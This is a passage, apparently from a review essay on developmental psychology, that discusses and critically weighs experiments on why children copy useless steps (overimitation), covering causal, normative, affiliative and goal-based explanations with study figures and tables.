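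In the second experiment, the useless step rang a bell. When the experimenter got a prize out for the child, Felix appeared and took it. The experimenter explained that the bell must have woken Felix, then left so that the child could get another prize quietly. Children kept performing the step that rang the bell.

Lyons and colleagues take this as a sign that the copying is involuntary. Hoehl and colleagues suggest instead that children in the race thought everyone, including Felix, ought to open the box this way, and were playing fair. The barrier makes this reading more plausible, since the children could not see him cheat. Fairness explains the bell result less well, because there the child risked losing a prize but was not competing with anyone. A child might follow a rule even at the risk of losing the prize, but the simpler explanation is that the child believed the prize would not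 come out otherwise.

In the third experiment, 27 children aged 3 to 5 saw the experimenter hit part of the object with a wand, either on purpose or accidentally while gesturing during a phone call. They copied the step only when it looked deliberate. Automatic causal encoding predicts this because it applies only to intentional actions. Most social explanations predict it too, since someone who hits an object by accident isn't showing anyone how things are done. The result mainly rules out the idea that children reproduce whatever they see happen to the object.

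### What experience does to the copying

The "copy everything now, refine later" account predicts that a child will drop a step after seeing the box open without it. The strong form of the automatic encoding account allows a new demonstration to replace what the child already knew. Which account the evidence favors depends roughly on how the child acquired that knowledge.

In a study by Wood and colleagues, which Hoehl and colleagues review, 5-year-olds who had explored a box themselves were later less likely to adopt useless steps than children who had first watched a puppet open it. The 5-year-olds who first saw an adult get a reward efficiently also performed useless steps no more often than at baseline when a second adult added them. In the 2014 clapping experiment, children who had copied useless steps readily dropped them when a second adult addressed the children and showed them the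 shortcut.

All of this looks like refinement, but when the second adult used the shortcut without communicating with the children, they went on copying the useless steps. They had just watched the box open without those steps, so either their causal beliefs were very hard to correct or they were copying for another reason. It is at least as hard to explain why the ten San children who had opened all three boxes by hand then copied every useless step. Speidel, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) likewise found that preschoolers who had copied an efficient two-step method added useless steps after a later demonstration, and that older children did so more than younger ones.

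Delaying the child's turn produces a result that neither hypothesis predicts. Simpson and Riggs gave some of the 90 children in their first experiment a turn straight after the demonstration and others a turn five to eight days later. Most of those who waited still opened the useful hatch, but they opened the useless one much less often than those who went straight away, and no more often than children who had never seen the demonstration. If the children had stored both steps as causes, it is unclear why only the useless one should fade. They could not have refined their method by experience, because they had not handled the box in the meantime. Simpson and Riggs suggest that children store a demonstration in two ways, as a set of actions to copy and as an account of what causes what, and that the second lasts longer. If so, the useless step was never firmly part of the child's causal account.

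### Children who call the step silly

Kenward and colleagues asked 5-year-olds directly what they were about to do with a box and why. Only about 10 per cent gave a causal reason for the useless step, and the rest could not say why they would do it. Hoehl and colleagues note that children can hold beliefs they cannot put into words, but these children could explain the useful step.

Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, asked children for ratings instead of reasons. The 94 children, aged 5 to 8, were given five simple tasks with familiar objects, such as taking a toy duck out of a box or building a tower of blocks. In each task, a demonstrator added a useless hand movement, such as tapping the lid twice or turning a block all the way round. The experimenter told the children to be as quick as they could. Afterwards the children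 saw the steps again one at a time and rated each from 1 (sensible, marked by a picture of a smartly dressed man) to 5 (silly, marked by a picture of a clown).

Sixty-two per cent of the children copied at least one useless step. On average they rated the useless steps between 1.4 and 2.2 points sillier than the useful ones, depending on the task. Children who copied a step also rated it as sillier than children who left it out did. If they had copied it because it seemed necessary, they should have found it more sensible.

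That last difference is only just significant (p = 0.05), and Marsh and colleagues calculated it as if each child's five tasks were independent observations, which overstates its certainty. But the argument requires only that copiers did not find the steps more sensible than the other children did. They didn't, even though they had less chance to discover that the step was unnecessary, since they never tried the task without it. A bigger doubt is that "silly" may not mean "unnecessary" to a 5-year-old, who might call a tap on a lid silly because it is funny.

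Copying also depended on factors that have little to do with removing the lid. Children who watched the demonstrator in person copied an average of 2.9 of the five useless steps, and those who watched her on video copied 1.2. Copying increased with age, although older children distinguished more sharply between silly and sensible steps. The older children copied less when the demonstrator looked at them just before the useless step. Marsh and colleagues had expected eye contact to increase copying, and suggest that it may have made these children think harder about the step.

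The study shows that children can copy a step they consider pointless, so false causal beliefs cannot be what Lyons, Young and Keil call "the true cause of overimitation". It does not rule out such beliefs in younger children faced with unfamiliar objects. Automatic causal encoding is a hypothesis about new objects, and Lyons's 3- to 5-year-olds could also pick out silly steps on familiar containers. Marsh and colleagues accept that children may copy because of causal mistakes before the age of five and may do so for social reasons later.

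### One tool or two

Most puzzle-box demonstrations use a single stick for every step, which might itself make the useless step look necessary. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (Frick, Schleihauf and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 131 French and German children aged 9 and 10, using the jar task, in which children hook out a bucket with a bent pipe cleaner. When the children had a minute to try it on their own, 69 per cent succeeded.

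All the children then watched a video of an adult making the hook. In one version, the adult first bent a useless loop at the other end of the pipe cleaner. In the other, the adult first laid a piece of string in a circle around the jar. Frick and colleagues estimated the chance of copying from a statistical model that took the other factors into account:

| Comparison | Chance of copying the useless step |
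|---|---|
| Same tool for both steps | 74% |
| Different tools | 50% |
| Child had failed before the video | 73% |
| Child had succeeded before the video | 51% |

The first comparison suggests that the usual one-stick design raises the rate of copying, and it may help explain why the rate was low in the group's earlier study with the jar. But the two versions differed in the useless step as well as the number of tools. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that a child could take the loop for a handle, and so see it as useful. A cleaner test would have the adult perform the same useless movement with either the pipe cleaner or a separate tool. The study also had no group that tried again without a demonstration, so some of the loops may not have been copies.

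Frick and colleagues think their results favour the causal explanation overall, partly because a smile from the demonstrator made no reliable difference (65 per cent copied with it and 60 per cent without). The effect of earlier success supports that explanation up to a point. A child who has succeeded knows that a hook is enough, while a child who has failed cannot tell which part of the demonstration their own attempt lacked. However, success was not randomly assigned, so the children who succeeded might already have been more independent. About half of them also still copied a step they had just managed without. The experimenter stayed in the room throughout, which may have given them a reason to copy unrelated to getting the bucket out.

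A combination of causes would explain the mixed evidence. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) reports that children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally at first, but preferred the kind ones once they knew more than one way to do the task. Children who know only one method may copy it without much thought about whether each step is needed or who is demonstrating it. Once they know a shorter method works, whether they keep the extra steps seems to depend more on the people involved.

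## Useless steps copied as norms or to fit in

Children who watch a woman rap the lid of a biscuit jar before opening it might copy this useless step for two social reasons. They may have learned it as a norm, a rule about how people ought to do something. Or they may want to be like her, or want her to like them, a motive psychologists call affiliation. Neither explanation requires them to think that rapping loosens the lid.

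A norm is more than a regularity in what people do, as Hoehl and colleagues point out. Those who accept it think that everyone taking part ought to comply, and they treat a departure as a mistake. Wanting to be like one particular woman gives a child a reason to rap the lid itself, but no reason to mind how anyone else opens the jar. The explanations therefore lead to different predictions:

| What happens | The child has learned a norm | The child wants to be like the demonstrator, or liked by her |
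|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator leaves | Keeps copying, since the rule still holds | Copies less, at least if it wanted her to see |
| A third person skips the step but still gets the prize | Objects | Has no reason to object |
| The demonstrator has behaved badly | Keeps copying, unless it doubts that she knows the rules | Copies less |

The best test is how a child responds when a third person omits the useless step. A child's behavior after the demonstrator leaves is harder to interpret, because people follow rules less carefully when nobody is watching, and a child who wants to resemble the demonstrator could keep rapping the lid in her absence.

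### Children who correct a puppet

Kenward, Karlsson and Persson proposed in 2011 that children treat useless steps as norms. In their study, few 5-year-olds could give a causal reason for the step they were about to perform, but most of the children said that they intended to perform it. According to Hoehl and colleagues, the 3- and 5-year-olds seemed to believe that they should perform the step, without being able to say whether the reason was practical or a matter of custom. Automatic causal encoding requires a more specific belief than this, and so does knowing a convention.

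In a 2012 follow-up by Kenward, children aged 3 to 5 watched a puppet leave out the useless step, and some criticised the puppet. But children objected significantly more when it did something plainly foolish, such as polishing jewels with a black marker pen instead of a cloth. They evidently protest at bad methods as well as broken customs, so we can't tell from a protest alone what kind of mistake the child thinks the puppet has made.

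Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, used the timing of children's protests to distinguish whether they thought a useless step was causally necessary or part of a larger activity. In the first case, a child may object when the puppet skips the step, but has no reason to keep objecting once the puppet has succeeded without it. In the second, the child still has reason to object. They compare this to football, where carrying the ball over the line by hand is efficient but breaks the rules.

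One study tested 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds on three games. In one game, the experimenter turned a clock hand on a separate box, which did nothing, and then lifted barriers so that a marble rolled down a slope and rang a bell. She told some of the children that she was going to ring the bell. With the others, she first showed them the bell ringing, then announced that she would do something else, called "daxing", and performed the whole sequence. After the child's turn, a puppet played twice, once with the useless step and once without, and rang the bell both times. The child then played again.

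Every child copied the useless step in at least one game before the puppet played, and all but one did so afterwards, although they copied it somewhat less often. The children protested 29 per cent of the times the puppet left the step out, and about half of them protested at least once. They hardly ever protested when the puppet included the step. In 84 per cent of the clear protests, they used the language of rules, for example by telling the puppet that it must play this way. They protested more when the game was daxing than when it was ringing the bell, and the same was true of protests made after the bell had rung.

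After each of the puppet's turns, the experimenter also asked whether it had played correctly. A child who guessed would call the shortcut wrong and the full sequence right a quarter of the time. The 5-year-olds gave this pair of answers more often than chance under both descriptions of the game, but the 3-year-olds did not do so under either.

Protests after the bell has rung are hard to explain as causal mistakes. They are also hard to explain as affiliation, unless the child thinks that everyone ought to be like the experimenter, which would itself be a norm. But the made-up name allows another explanation. A child who has learned that daxing means turning the clock hand and then ringing the bell may object that the puppet did not dax only to correct the use of the word, without thinking that anyone ought to dax. The 5-year-olds' answers about ringing the bell are better evidence of a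 norm, because the puppet did ring it. However, the repeated question, which each child had heard four times by the start of the third game, may have suggested that there was a right way to play.

Another difficulty for the norm account is that the description changed the children's protests but made no reliable difference to their own copying. Keupp and colleagues had expected it to change both. Copying was so common under both descriptions that it had little room to rise. But many children may also have copied for some other reason and thought about what the puppet ought to do only when they saw it play. About half of them never clearly protested. Some may have been shy, but these children may also have copied for reasons unrelated to a norm.

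### Wording, company and the end of the action

Adults seldom say which actions are conventions, so children would need some other way to tell. In *Stick to the script*, Herrmann, Legare and colleagues (2013) propose that children can interpret an action instrumentally, looking for a physical reason for each step, or conventionally, looking for a custom. The researchers also call the conventional reading a ritual stance. If they are right, cues that favor this reading should make children copy more faithfully.

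Herrmann and colleagues showed each of 259 children, aged 3 to 6, one of eight combinations of wording and demonstrators. Some children saw one person demonstrate twice, while others saw two people demonstrate once each. Hoehl and colleagues report that children copied more faithfully when the wording presented the action as a convention and when they had seen several people act the same way.

Two people acting in unison are good evidence of a convention, because they would be unlikely to tap a lid at the same moment if they only wanted the biscuits inside. But a second demonstrator also gives the child another person to fit in with and some further evidence that the method works. The effect of adding a second demonstrator is therefore compatible with all the main explanations of overimitation.

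Wording is easier to interpret. Children copy useless steps more after hearing that everyone always does it this way than after hearing a demonstrator announce what she is going to do (Clegg and Legare, 2016). The physical evidence about the object is the same in both cases. However, telling a child that everyone does it this way also makes it fairly clear what the adult would like the child to do, so wanting to please her could contribute to the result.

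The way an action ends is a third cue. Suppose the woman raps the lid, puts the spoon back where it was and leaves the jar shut. Nothing has changed, so no physical result can explain the rap. In 2014 Watson-Jones and colleagues found that preschoolers copied more faithfully when the objects ended up as they had started than when the action changed something. Legare and colleagues tested the same cue in 2015 with 57 children aged 4 and 5, and tested wording with another 211 aged 4 to 6. They concluded, according to *Selective Imitation Makes For Precocious Social Learners* in Neuroscience News, that the distinction between instrumental and conventional behavior develops early and is fundamental to how people learn a culture.

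Copying actions that leave everything as it was is not overimitation in the strict sense, because there is no outcome to which a step could be irrelevant. A child might also copy such actions because the movement itself seems to be the point, without thinking that other people should do the same. Nielsen, Kapitány and Elkins avoided part of this problem in a 2015 experiment by placing the useless steps after the adult had obtained the prize. Children often copied those steps too, as many did with the useless hatch in Simpson and Riggs's study.

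If children can read the same action in either way, they should be able to leave out a useless step when only the result matters. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) found that children copied less and protested less when the action took place in a different context. This flexibility fits badly with the idea that children believe the step is causally necessary, since it would then be just as necessary in the new context.

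Children also weigh a convention against other rules. In a 2016 study by Keupp's group, the useless step made the experimenter lose something valuable. Children then copied it less, whether the demonstration had stressed the result or the convention, and the loss also changed how they protested at what the puppet did. Hoehl and colleagues think that affiliation alone cannot explain the drop in copying. This seems too quick, because a child who wants the experimenter's approval has an obvious reason not to lose her things. The protests support their view better, since they concern the puppet's actions rather than the child's own.

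### Copying to be like someone

The best-known evidence that children copy useless steps to affiliate comes from a 2011 study by Nielsen and Blank. Children watched two adults get a reward from a container, one with useless steps and one without. One adult then left, and the other handed the container to the child. Children performed the useless steps if the adult who had used them stayed, but omitted them if she left. All the children had seen both demonstrations, so ignorance of the shorter method cannot explain the difference.

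It is less clear that the children wanted to be liked. Having seen two ways of doing the task, they may reasonably have assumed that each adult had her own rule, and followed the rule of whoever was in the room. Adding a puppet would help to decide between these explanations. If the children were adapting to a local rule, they should also expect the puppet to do the task the way the adult still in the room does it.

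In *The Social Side of Imitation*, Over and Carpenter use results like these to argue more broadly that what a child copies depends on its goals and on the social pressure it feels. A child who mainly wants to learn a skill copies selectively if it trusts its own ability, but more exactly if it has struggled with a similar task. A child who wants to be like someone copies faithfully whether or not the details help. Their account does not require a rule that infants copy selectively and older children copy everything. The evidence does not fit that rule either, since Meltzoff's infants pressed a lamp with their foreheads and adults in some experiments copy selectively.

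Some evidence shows that children use imitation to communicate. Five-year-olds try to make their copying visible to the demonstrator. In a 2023 experiment by Altinok and colleagues, a barrier stood between the child and the demonstrator, and children performed the action above it, even though this often made their copying less accurate. Children also copied a demonstrator more faithfully after watching a video in which a group of shapes excluded one shape. Over and Carpenter interpret this as a sign that the thought of exclusion made the children want to show that they belonged.

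In one experiment on social pressure that Over and Carpenter describe, 4-year-olds answered questions after hearing other people give an obviously wrong answer. The children went along with the majority on about 40 per cent of trials when they answered in public, but almost never when they answered in private.

That contrast is a problem for explaining overimitation by pressure from an audience. In several experiments, children still copy useless steps well above the baseline when they are alone. If they copied only for people watching, this copying should also almost vanish in private. In the 2014 study by Hoehl and others that included clapping, 5-year-olds copied about as much from a stranger who never spoke to them or looked at them as from an adult who had played with them and addressed them. The children were alone when they copied, so they could not please the stranger or expect anything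 from her. Whiten and colleagues similarly argue that social theories cannot readily explain why the zoo visitors copied useless steps.

Over and Carpenter can reply that people feel social pressure even when nobody is there. This is surely true of adults, but it makes the account harder to test, because the account then no longer predicts that children will copy less when they are alone. Their account also attributes norm learning to both wanting to learn and wanting to belong, so it is compatible with the protests against the puppet. It predicts that a child's ties to its group should matter, and Over and Carpenter cite a study in which children protested when members of their own group broke conventions but not when outsiders did.

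#### Groups, toddlers and parents

If affiliation drives overimitation, children should copy useless steps more from people they identify with, but the results are mixed. Preschoolers in one study copied more from a member of their own "team". In another, which used a puzzle box and two demonstrators in succession, arbitrary group divisions did not affect whether children kept the useless steps. Being left out has increased accurate copying among 5- and 6-year-olds, but in a 2025 study the older preschoolers copied more after a game that included them than after one that did not.

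Dragon and Poulin-Dubois (2025), in *I wanna be like you*, looked for a link between group preference and copying useless steps before the preschool years, measuring each in a separate task. They showed 73 infants aged 16 to 21 months how to open three boxes, each with two useful steps and one useless one. In the other task, the infants watched a woman and a small humanoid robot on a screen, each seeming to offer an identical toy, and could reach for either toy. The researchers expected infants who preferred the woman's toy to copy more of the useless steps.

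They found no such link, but the result is weak evidence about affiliation because the infants showed no preference for the woman. Twenty-four reached more often for her toys, 22 for the robot's, and 12 for both equally. On average the infants chose a toy on only about two of the four trials, so each infant's score is a very rough measure. At that age, choosing between a woman and a robot may also have little to do with belonging to a group.

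Copying was rare as well. Twenty-nine of 71 infants (41 per cent) performed at least one useless step, and the average infant copied about one step in six. These figures exclude a few infants removed as statistical outliers, including everyone who had copied the useless step on one of the boxes. The study had no comparison group that saw no demonstration, so some of the steps counted as copying may have been ordinary play. The same laboratory reports that children who overimitate more at about four and a half also tend to prefer children of their own gender and ethnicity.

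Children should be readier to copy useless steps from their parents, since few are indifferent to them. In *Watch me*, Bach and Pauen (2026) gave 160 German children aged 4 and 5 a transparent jar with a biscuit in it and a lid that unscrewed easily. Half saw an unfamiliar experimenter open it with some useless steps in a laboratory, and the others saw their caregiver do so at home. In each setting, some of the adults said that this was how it should be done and others did not. Neither the setting nor the wording made a significant difference on its own, but the normative wording increased copying in the laboratory and had no effect at home.

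The lack of an overall difference between parent and stranger is weak evidence against the affiliation account. However, the setting changed along with the person, so at home a stronger wish to copy the parent might have offset a weaker sense that the task had rules. A simple norm account also does not predict the limits on the effect of wording. Children at home may already know how their family opens jars, and a single sentence from a parent may not change that. In a laboratory, they have less prior knowledge to rely on and may listen more carefully for the rules.

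In *Parental models and overimitation in 5-year-old children*, Mackie, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) had 52 Austrian children watch either a parent or a stranger open a new puzzle box with useless steps. After the children had taken a turn, they saw the other adult use a shortcut. At first, children copied the useless steps slightly more when a parent had shown them. After seeing the shortcut, only the children who had learned the useless steps from a parent copied them less. Some children protested when their parent used the shortcut, and defended the stranger's longer way.

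Only the small initial difference fits the idea that children copy to be like the people they are attached to. Their behavior after the shortcut was the opposite of what that idea seems to predict. It makes more sense if the children thought the stranger knew how to use this box and the parent did not, or if they felt freer to correct a parent. In either case, they were treating the longer way as the correct one.

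### The adult who tore up a picture

A child's wish to be like the demonstrator should weaken if the child has just seen her do something nasty. Hanna Schleihauf and Stefanie Hoehl tested this in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* with 89 children whose average age was about five and a half. The 61 in the main part of the study coloured pictures with three experimenters. One experimenter held up her picture and said she was happy with it. A second took it, tore it up and threw it away. The third comforted the victim and gave her a new picture.

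The victim then left, and the child saw a transparent box containing golden marbles that it could exchange for stickers. For 28 children, the kind experimenter got a marble out by clapping, pushing a lever back and forth, tapping a rod on her palm, pushing a button and finally inserting the rod, which had a magnet that picked up the marble. The first four steps had no effect. For the other 33 children, the unkind experimenter demonstrated the same sequence. One of the experimenters told the child to get a marble however it liked, and both left the room. After the child's turn, the other experimenter used the rod alone, and the child had a second turn. A baseline group of 28 had one turn without a demonstration.

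The table gives the average number of useless steps, out of four, that a child performed.

| | Kind adult showed the useless steps | Unkind adult showed the useless steps | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | 2.14 | 1.61 | 0.60 |
| Second turn, after the other adult's shortcut | 1.21 | 0.97 | |

On the first turn, both demonstrations raised copying well above the baseline, with no significant difference between them. Copying fell in both groups after the shortcut, and stayed reliably above the baseline only among children who had learned the steps from the kind adult.

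The figures only weakly support Schleihauf and Hoehl's conclusion that children prefer the kind adult once they know another solution. The two groups did not differ reliably on the second turn. Only one group's score passed a threshold above the baseline, but that does not show that the groups differed. The gap between them shrank from about half a step on the first turn to about a quarter on the second, when it should have grown if the demonstrator's conduct mattered only once children knew the shortcut. Schleihauf and Hoehl acknowledge that this predicted change was not significant, and suggest that it might have been if the experimenters had stayed in the room.

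The experiment does show that children will copy someone they have just seen hurt another person. Other studies also find little effect of the demonstrator's morals. Children aged 4 to 8 in Brisbane and in Borroloola, a remote Australian town, copied kind and unkind models at similar rates. An experiment by Wilks and colleagues found that children of the same ages mostly stuck with their own group's method even after members of the group had behaved badly. That result could be explained by affiliation with a group, but not with a likeable individual.

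#### A fast process and a slow one

Schleihauf and Hoehl explain their results with two processes. In the fast one, children copy an intentional step without considering what it is for. This happens when the step looks like an ordinary useful action on the object, such as pushing a button, and when children are in a hurry or have a lot to think about. The slow process begins when children learn of a shorter method or notice that the step cannot work. They then consider their options, and whether they keep the step depends partly on whether they want to follow a rule or be like someone.

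The two-process account explains why contact with the box matters. Across the whole experiment, children had an estimated 56 per cent chance of copying a step that touched the box and a 10 per cent chance of copying one that did not. As with the disconnected halves of the Igloo, a wish to follow a rule or resemble someone does not explain the difference. On this account, a child stops to think about a clap because it plainly has no effect on a marble, and a child who is alone then has little reason to copy it.

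The contact figure is hard to interpret because half the baseline children pushed the lever without seeing anyone do it. The share was only slightly higher after a demonstration, when 35 of 61 children pushed it on their first turn. The button is better evidence because only 3 of 28 children pushed it without a demonstration, while 45 of 61 did after one.

No child tapped the rod without a demonstration. On the first turn, 15 of the 28 children who had seen the kind adult tap it copied her, compared with only 8 of the 33 who had seen the unkind adult do so. This difference fits the account, though the main analysis does not bring it out. If a step that cannot work makes a child think about whether to copy it, the demonstrator's conduct should matter for that step from the start, and here it may have done. But the published counts allow several such comparisons, and the gap for clapping is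 much smaller, so the difference is a reason to run a new experiment rather than a finding.

Rushing children tests the fast process more directly, and the existing evidence does not support that account. If time pressure keeps children from thinking about a step, they should copy it at least as much when rushed. In Lyons's hurried follow-up, they instead copied much less on the Puzzle Box, although forgetting might explain some of the drop.

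### Whether one mechanism is enough

No single motive can explain all these results. Mistakes about what causes what cannot explain why children object after the puppet has rung the bell. Wanting to affiliate with a person does not explain those objections, or why children copy a stranger who ignores them and an adult who tears up a picture. A norm explains the objections well, but it does not explain why children who are alone tend to drop steps that do not touch the box, or why 3-year-olds copy a step but then do not call it a mistake to leave it out. The questions may have been too hard for the 3-year-olds, as Keupp and colleagues suggest, since children of that age did protest spontaneously.

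A single framework might still accommodate several motives. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) propose that children represent an action at several levels of a hierarchy of goals. A child watching the woman at the biscuit jar could take her goal to be having a biscuit, opening the jar in the proper way, or both. A child who adopts only the first goal can skip the rap. For a child who wants to open the jar properly, the rap is part of the goal, so leaving it out would be a failure even if the child got the biscuit. Hoehl and colleagues note that the same scheme can include affiliation, because a child may want to do something the way a particular person likes it done.

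This framework has an advantage over the two-process account, which divides children's thinking into fast and slow but does not specify which social motive will guide their copying once they slow down. In Mackie's experiment, children kept the stranger's steps and dropped their parent's, while Schleihauf and Hoehl expected them to keep the steps of the person they liked. A hierarchy of goals can describe both outcomes, but only because it allows the child any goal that would make the copying sensible. It explains little unless researchers identify the child's goal independently of what the child copies.

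Children's protests could help separate these two explanations, but nobody in these studies used them to predict what the same child would do alone. Researchers could let each child correct a puppet that skips the useless step, then show the child the shortcut and leave the room. If children copy the step because they see it as a norm, those who protested most should be the most likely to keep doing it in private. If they mainly want the demonstrator to see that they are like her, many who had copied the step perfectly should drop it as soon as she leaves, and protesting should predict very little about who keeps it.

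## When the manner of an action is taken as its goal

An observer who assumes that people act efficiently can explain a seemingly wasteful act by attributing a different goal. Suppose it takes three seconds to open the biscuit jar directly and five to rap the lid and then open it. If the woman only wants a biscuit, rapping the lid wastes two seconds. But if she also wants to rap the lid, the manner of her action is part of her goal. Opening the jar directly no longer achieves that goal, and the five-second method is the fastest that does.

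Someone who wants to perform a movement for its own sake, as in dance, has a movement-based goal. An external goal is a change in the world, such as reaching an object, and any movement that brings it about will do. But an observer could make any action look efficient, however absurd, by supposing that the person wanted to make exactly those movements. The concept of a movement-based goal is therefore useful only if people do attribute such goals, under conditions that researchers can specify in advance.

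### The mouse and the house

In *Twelve- and 18-month-olds copy actions in terms of goals*, Carpenter, Call and Tomasello (2005) had an adult make a toy mouse hop across a mat with sound effects while infants of 12 and 18 months watched. In one condition the mouse ended up in a toy house, and in the other it stopped at the same place with no house there. Infants of both ages usually put the mouse in the house without the hopping or the noises, but they copied the hopping and the noises when there was no house. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that infants took getting the mouse into the house to be the final goal when they could see a house, and otherwise took the hopping itself to be the goal.

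This is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which a toy dog jumped down a chimney. The dog also ended up in a house, yet most of the infants who had seen the open door copied the chimney route. Nothing forced the mouse to hop, so infants who look for a reason behind a free choice should have copied the hop too. The results may differ because Schwier and colleagues made the easier option obvious. The adult tapped the open door, told the infant that it was open, and paused the dog in front of it before making it leap. Hopping across a mat is barely harder than sliding, and nobody had pointed out an alternative to the infants who saw the mouse.

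A toy house might also simply invite infants to put things in it, whatever they think the adult wants. To check this, Sakkalou, Ellis-Davies and colleagues (2013), in *Infants show stability of goal-directed imitation*, added a condition with towers, which have no inside. An adult made toy animals hop along a board, and each of 37 infants aged 13 months had one turn in each condition. The published averages correspond to these counts:

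| What stood at the end of the board | Infants who put an animal there | Infants who made an animal hop |
|---|---|---|
| Houses | 13 (35%) | 3 (8%) |
| Towers | 11 (30%) | 4 (11%) |
| Nothing | 1 (3%) | 7 (19%) |

Infants used the towers almost as often as the houses, so a house's inside is not what makes them copy the end location. But the claim about movement-based goals is that infants hop more when there is nothing to reach. Testing it requires comparing hopping between conditions, and Sakkalou and colleagues compared placing with hopping within each condition. Only four more infants hopped with an empty board than with houses. Even if no infant hopped with houses but not with an empty board, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in eight. The study is good evidence that infants copy an end location when an object marks it, but only weak evidence that they copy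 the movement more when nothing does.

A month later, the same infants did another task in which an adult's tone of voice marked one action as deliberate and another as accidental. Infants who had copied according to the apparent goal at 13 months also copied more of the deliberate actions at 14 months. Sakkalou and colleagues attribute this to a general ability to understand intentions. However, 10 of the 16 infants in their comparison group had neither hopped an animal nor placed one, so the comparison is partly between infants who joined in the first task and infants who did not.

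#### Telling infants where the animal lives

What infants copy depends on what they already know as well as on the visible end point. In *Sensitivity to communicative relevance tells young children what to imitate*, Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra (2009) kept the house in place throughout and varied what infants knew about it beforehand. They tested 39 infants aged 18 months, 13 in each of three conditions. Each infant watched an adult make an animal hop or slide into the house and then had a turn, repeating this up to four times with a different animal each time. The table gives the average share of turns on which infants copied each part of the action.

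| Before the demonstration | Copied the hop or slide | Put the animal in the house |
|---|---|---|
| The adult chatted about the animal, for example its bushy tail | 46% | 100% |
| The adult put the animal in the house and said it lived there | 78% | 76% |
| The infant put the animal in the house unprompted | 37% | 92% |

Infants whom the adult had told about the house copied the movement more and the outcome less, although they had seen the outcome twice. Southgate and colleagues explain this by relevance, arguing that infants expect an adult who addresses them to tell them something new. Once she has said where the animal lives, the new information is how it gets there. Infants who had put the animal in the house themselves also knew it could go there, but she had not yet told them, and they behaved much like infants with no advance information.

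Southgate and colleagues present this as evidence that infants do not simply copy whatever they take the goal to be. But goals may still explain the result. An adult who has just put the animal straight into the house has shown that she can do so without hopping it across the mat. When she then hops it, getting it into the house no longer explains the hop, so the infant has reason to think she wants the hop as well. An infant who put the animal in the house without help has learned less about what the adult can do. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by letting the infant see the adult put the animal in the house without addressing anyone. Infants should then copy the hop more if they judge efficiency, but not if they look for what is new in a message.

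The size of the effect is also uncertain. The difference between the first two groups is 31 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 25 either way. In the original study, infants who saw the mouse go into a house copied its movement only 15 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent in Southgate and colleagues' most similar condition. This gap between the studies is as large as the effect of the advance information. Southgate and colleagues suggest that part of it arose because the original study used two houses, which gave infants an extra detail of the outcome to get right.

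### What adults say about a jumping cartoon

Infants can't say what they think someone is trying to do, so Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, asked adults. In three online experiments, people watched a cartoon character called Tim and wrote down what he intended.

In the first experiment, Tim jumped, moved to one side and back, jumped again and moved to the other side and back. Twenty-six viewers saw him with coloured balls above him and a coloured box on either side, so that he seemed to be sorting the balls. All 26 said that this was his intention. Another 102 viewers saw the same movements in an empty space. Fifty of them (49 per cent) wrote that he intended the movements themselves, for example to jump and then slide. Thirty-three imagined an external goal, such as reaching for something overhead, and a few said that he was dancing or exercising.

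Viewers then saw Tim make one more move and said whether they had expected it. Of those who had seen the empty space and named only the movements as his goal, 36 of 43 expected the left-right pattern to continue. Among viewers of the same film who had named only an external goal, 15 of 26 did, which is no better than guessing. The answers about Tim's goal were therefore more than a choice of words, since people who described his goal differently also made different predictions.

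The second experiment varied whether Tim moved on purpose. Of 30 viewers who saw him move by himself, 14 said that he intended the movements, compared with none of 30 who saw him asleep and pushed along the same path by a machine. Schachner and Carey also asked what Tim was keeping secret, to check whether people describe what they have just seen when they have no better answer. Nobody named the movements, and most said that they did not know or that he had no secret.

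In the third experiment, Tim always moved on purpose and the objects stayed the same. He held a star and hopped towards a box with a star on its label. In some versions, he then hopped away. Each row of the table covers 30 viewers, some of whom gave more than one answer or another kind of answer.

| Tim's path | Named the movement as the goal | Named an external goal |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the box | 0 | 28 |
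| Towards, away | 10 | 12 |
| Towards, away, towards | 12 | 15 |
| Towards, away, towards, away | 13 | 16 |
| Towards, away, towards, away, towards | 10 | 14 |

Extra repetition made little difference, and it did not matter whether Tim ended where he had started. When he did, 23 of 60 viewers named the movement as his goal, compared with 22 of 60 when he hopped away but finished nearer the box. This result is relevant to the finding that preschoolers copy more faithfully when an adult leaves every object as it was. Such an action is also an inefficient way to achieve any external result, and Schachner and Carey suggest that this inefficiency may be what prompts children to copy it so closely.

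Across the three experiments, people named a movement as the goal only when it was intentional and was not an efficient way to reach any plausible external goal. Even when both conditions held, many viewers still named an external goal, and in every version in which Tim hopped away, they outnumbered those who named a movement. Some wrote that he was hesitating to put the star in the box, or teasing it.

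#### Why the movement is a last resort

Schachner and Carey explain this order of preference with Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer weighs how likely each goal was beforehand and how well it predicts what the agent does. Countless movements could be goals in themselves, so any particular one starts out very unlikely.

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Tim wants to put the star in the box. The viewer also thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he wants to perform some routine for its own sake, spread evenly over 100 possible routines, which leaves 0.3 per cent for each. Tim hops towards the box. If someone who wants to reach the box would move this way half the time, and someone performing exactly this routine always would, the comparison is:

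- Reaching the box: 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15
- Performing this routine: 0.003 × 1 = 0.003

The box is 50 times as likely to be the goal. Suppose that Tim also hops away, and that someone who wanted to reach the box would do this only once in 2,000 times. The figure for the box drops to 0.30 × 0.0005 = 0.00015, while that for a routine of hopping there and back is still 0.003, so the routine is now 20 times as likely. The numbers are invented, but the reversal does not depend on their exact values. Real viewers were less decisive, perhaps because they could think of other external goals, such as teasing, that also fit the path.

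### From movement goals to overimitation

Schachner and Carey propose that children overimitate because they make the same inference. A child who sees an adult tap a clear box and then open it would attribute two subgoals to her: tapping the box and opening it. Király's group suggests something similar about infants and the lamp. If this is right, overimitation is a form of emulation in which one of the results the child reproduces is a movement.

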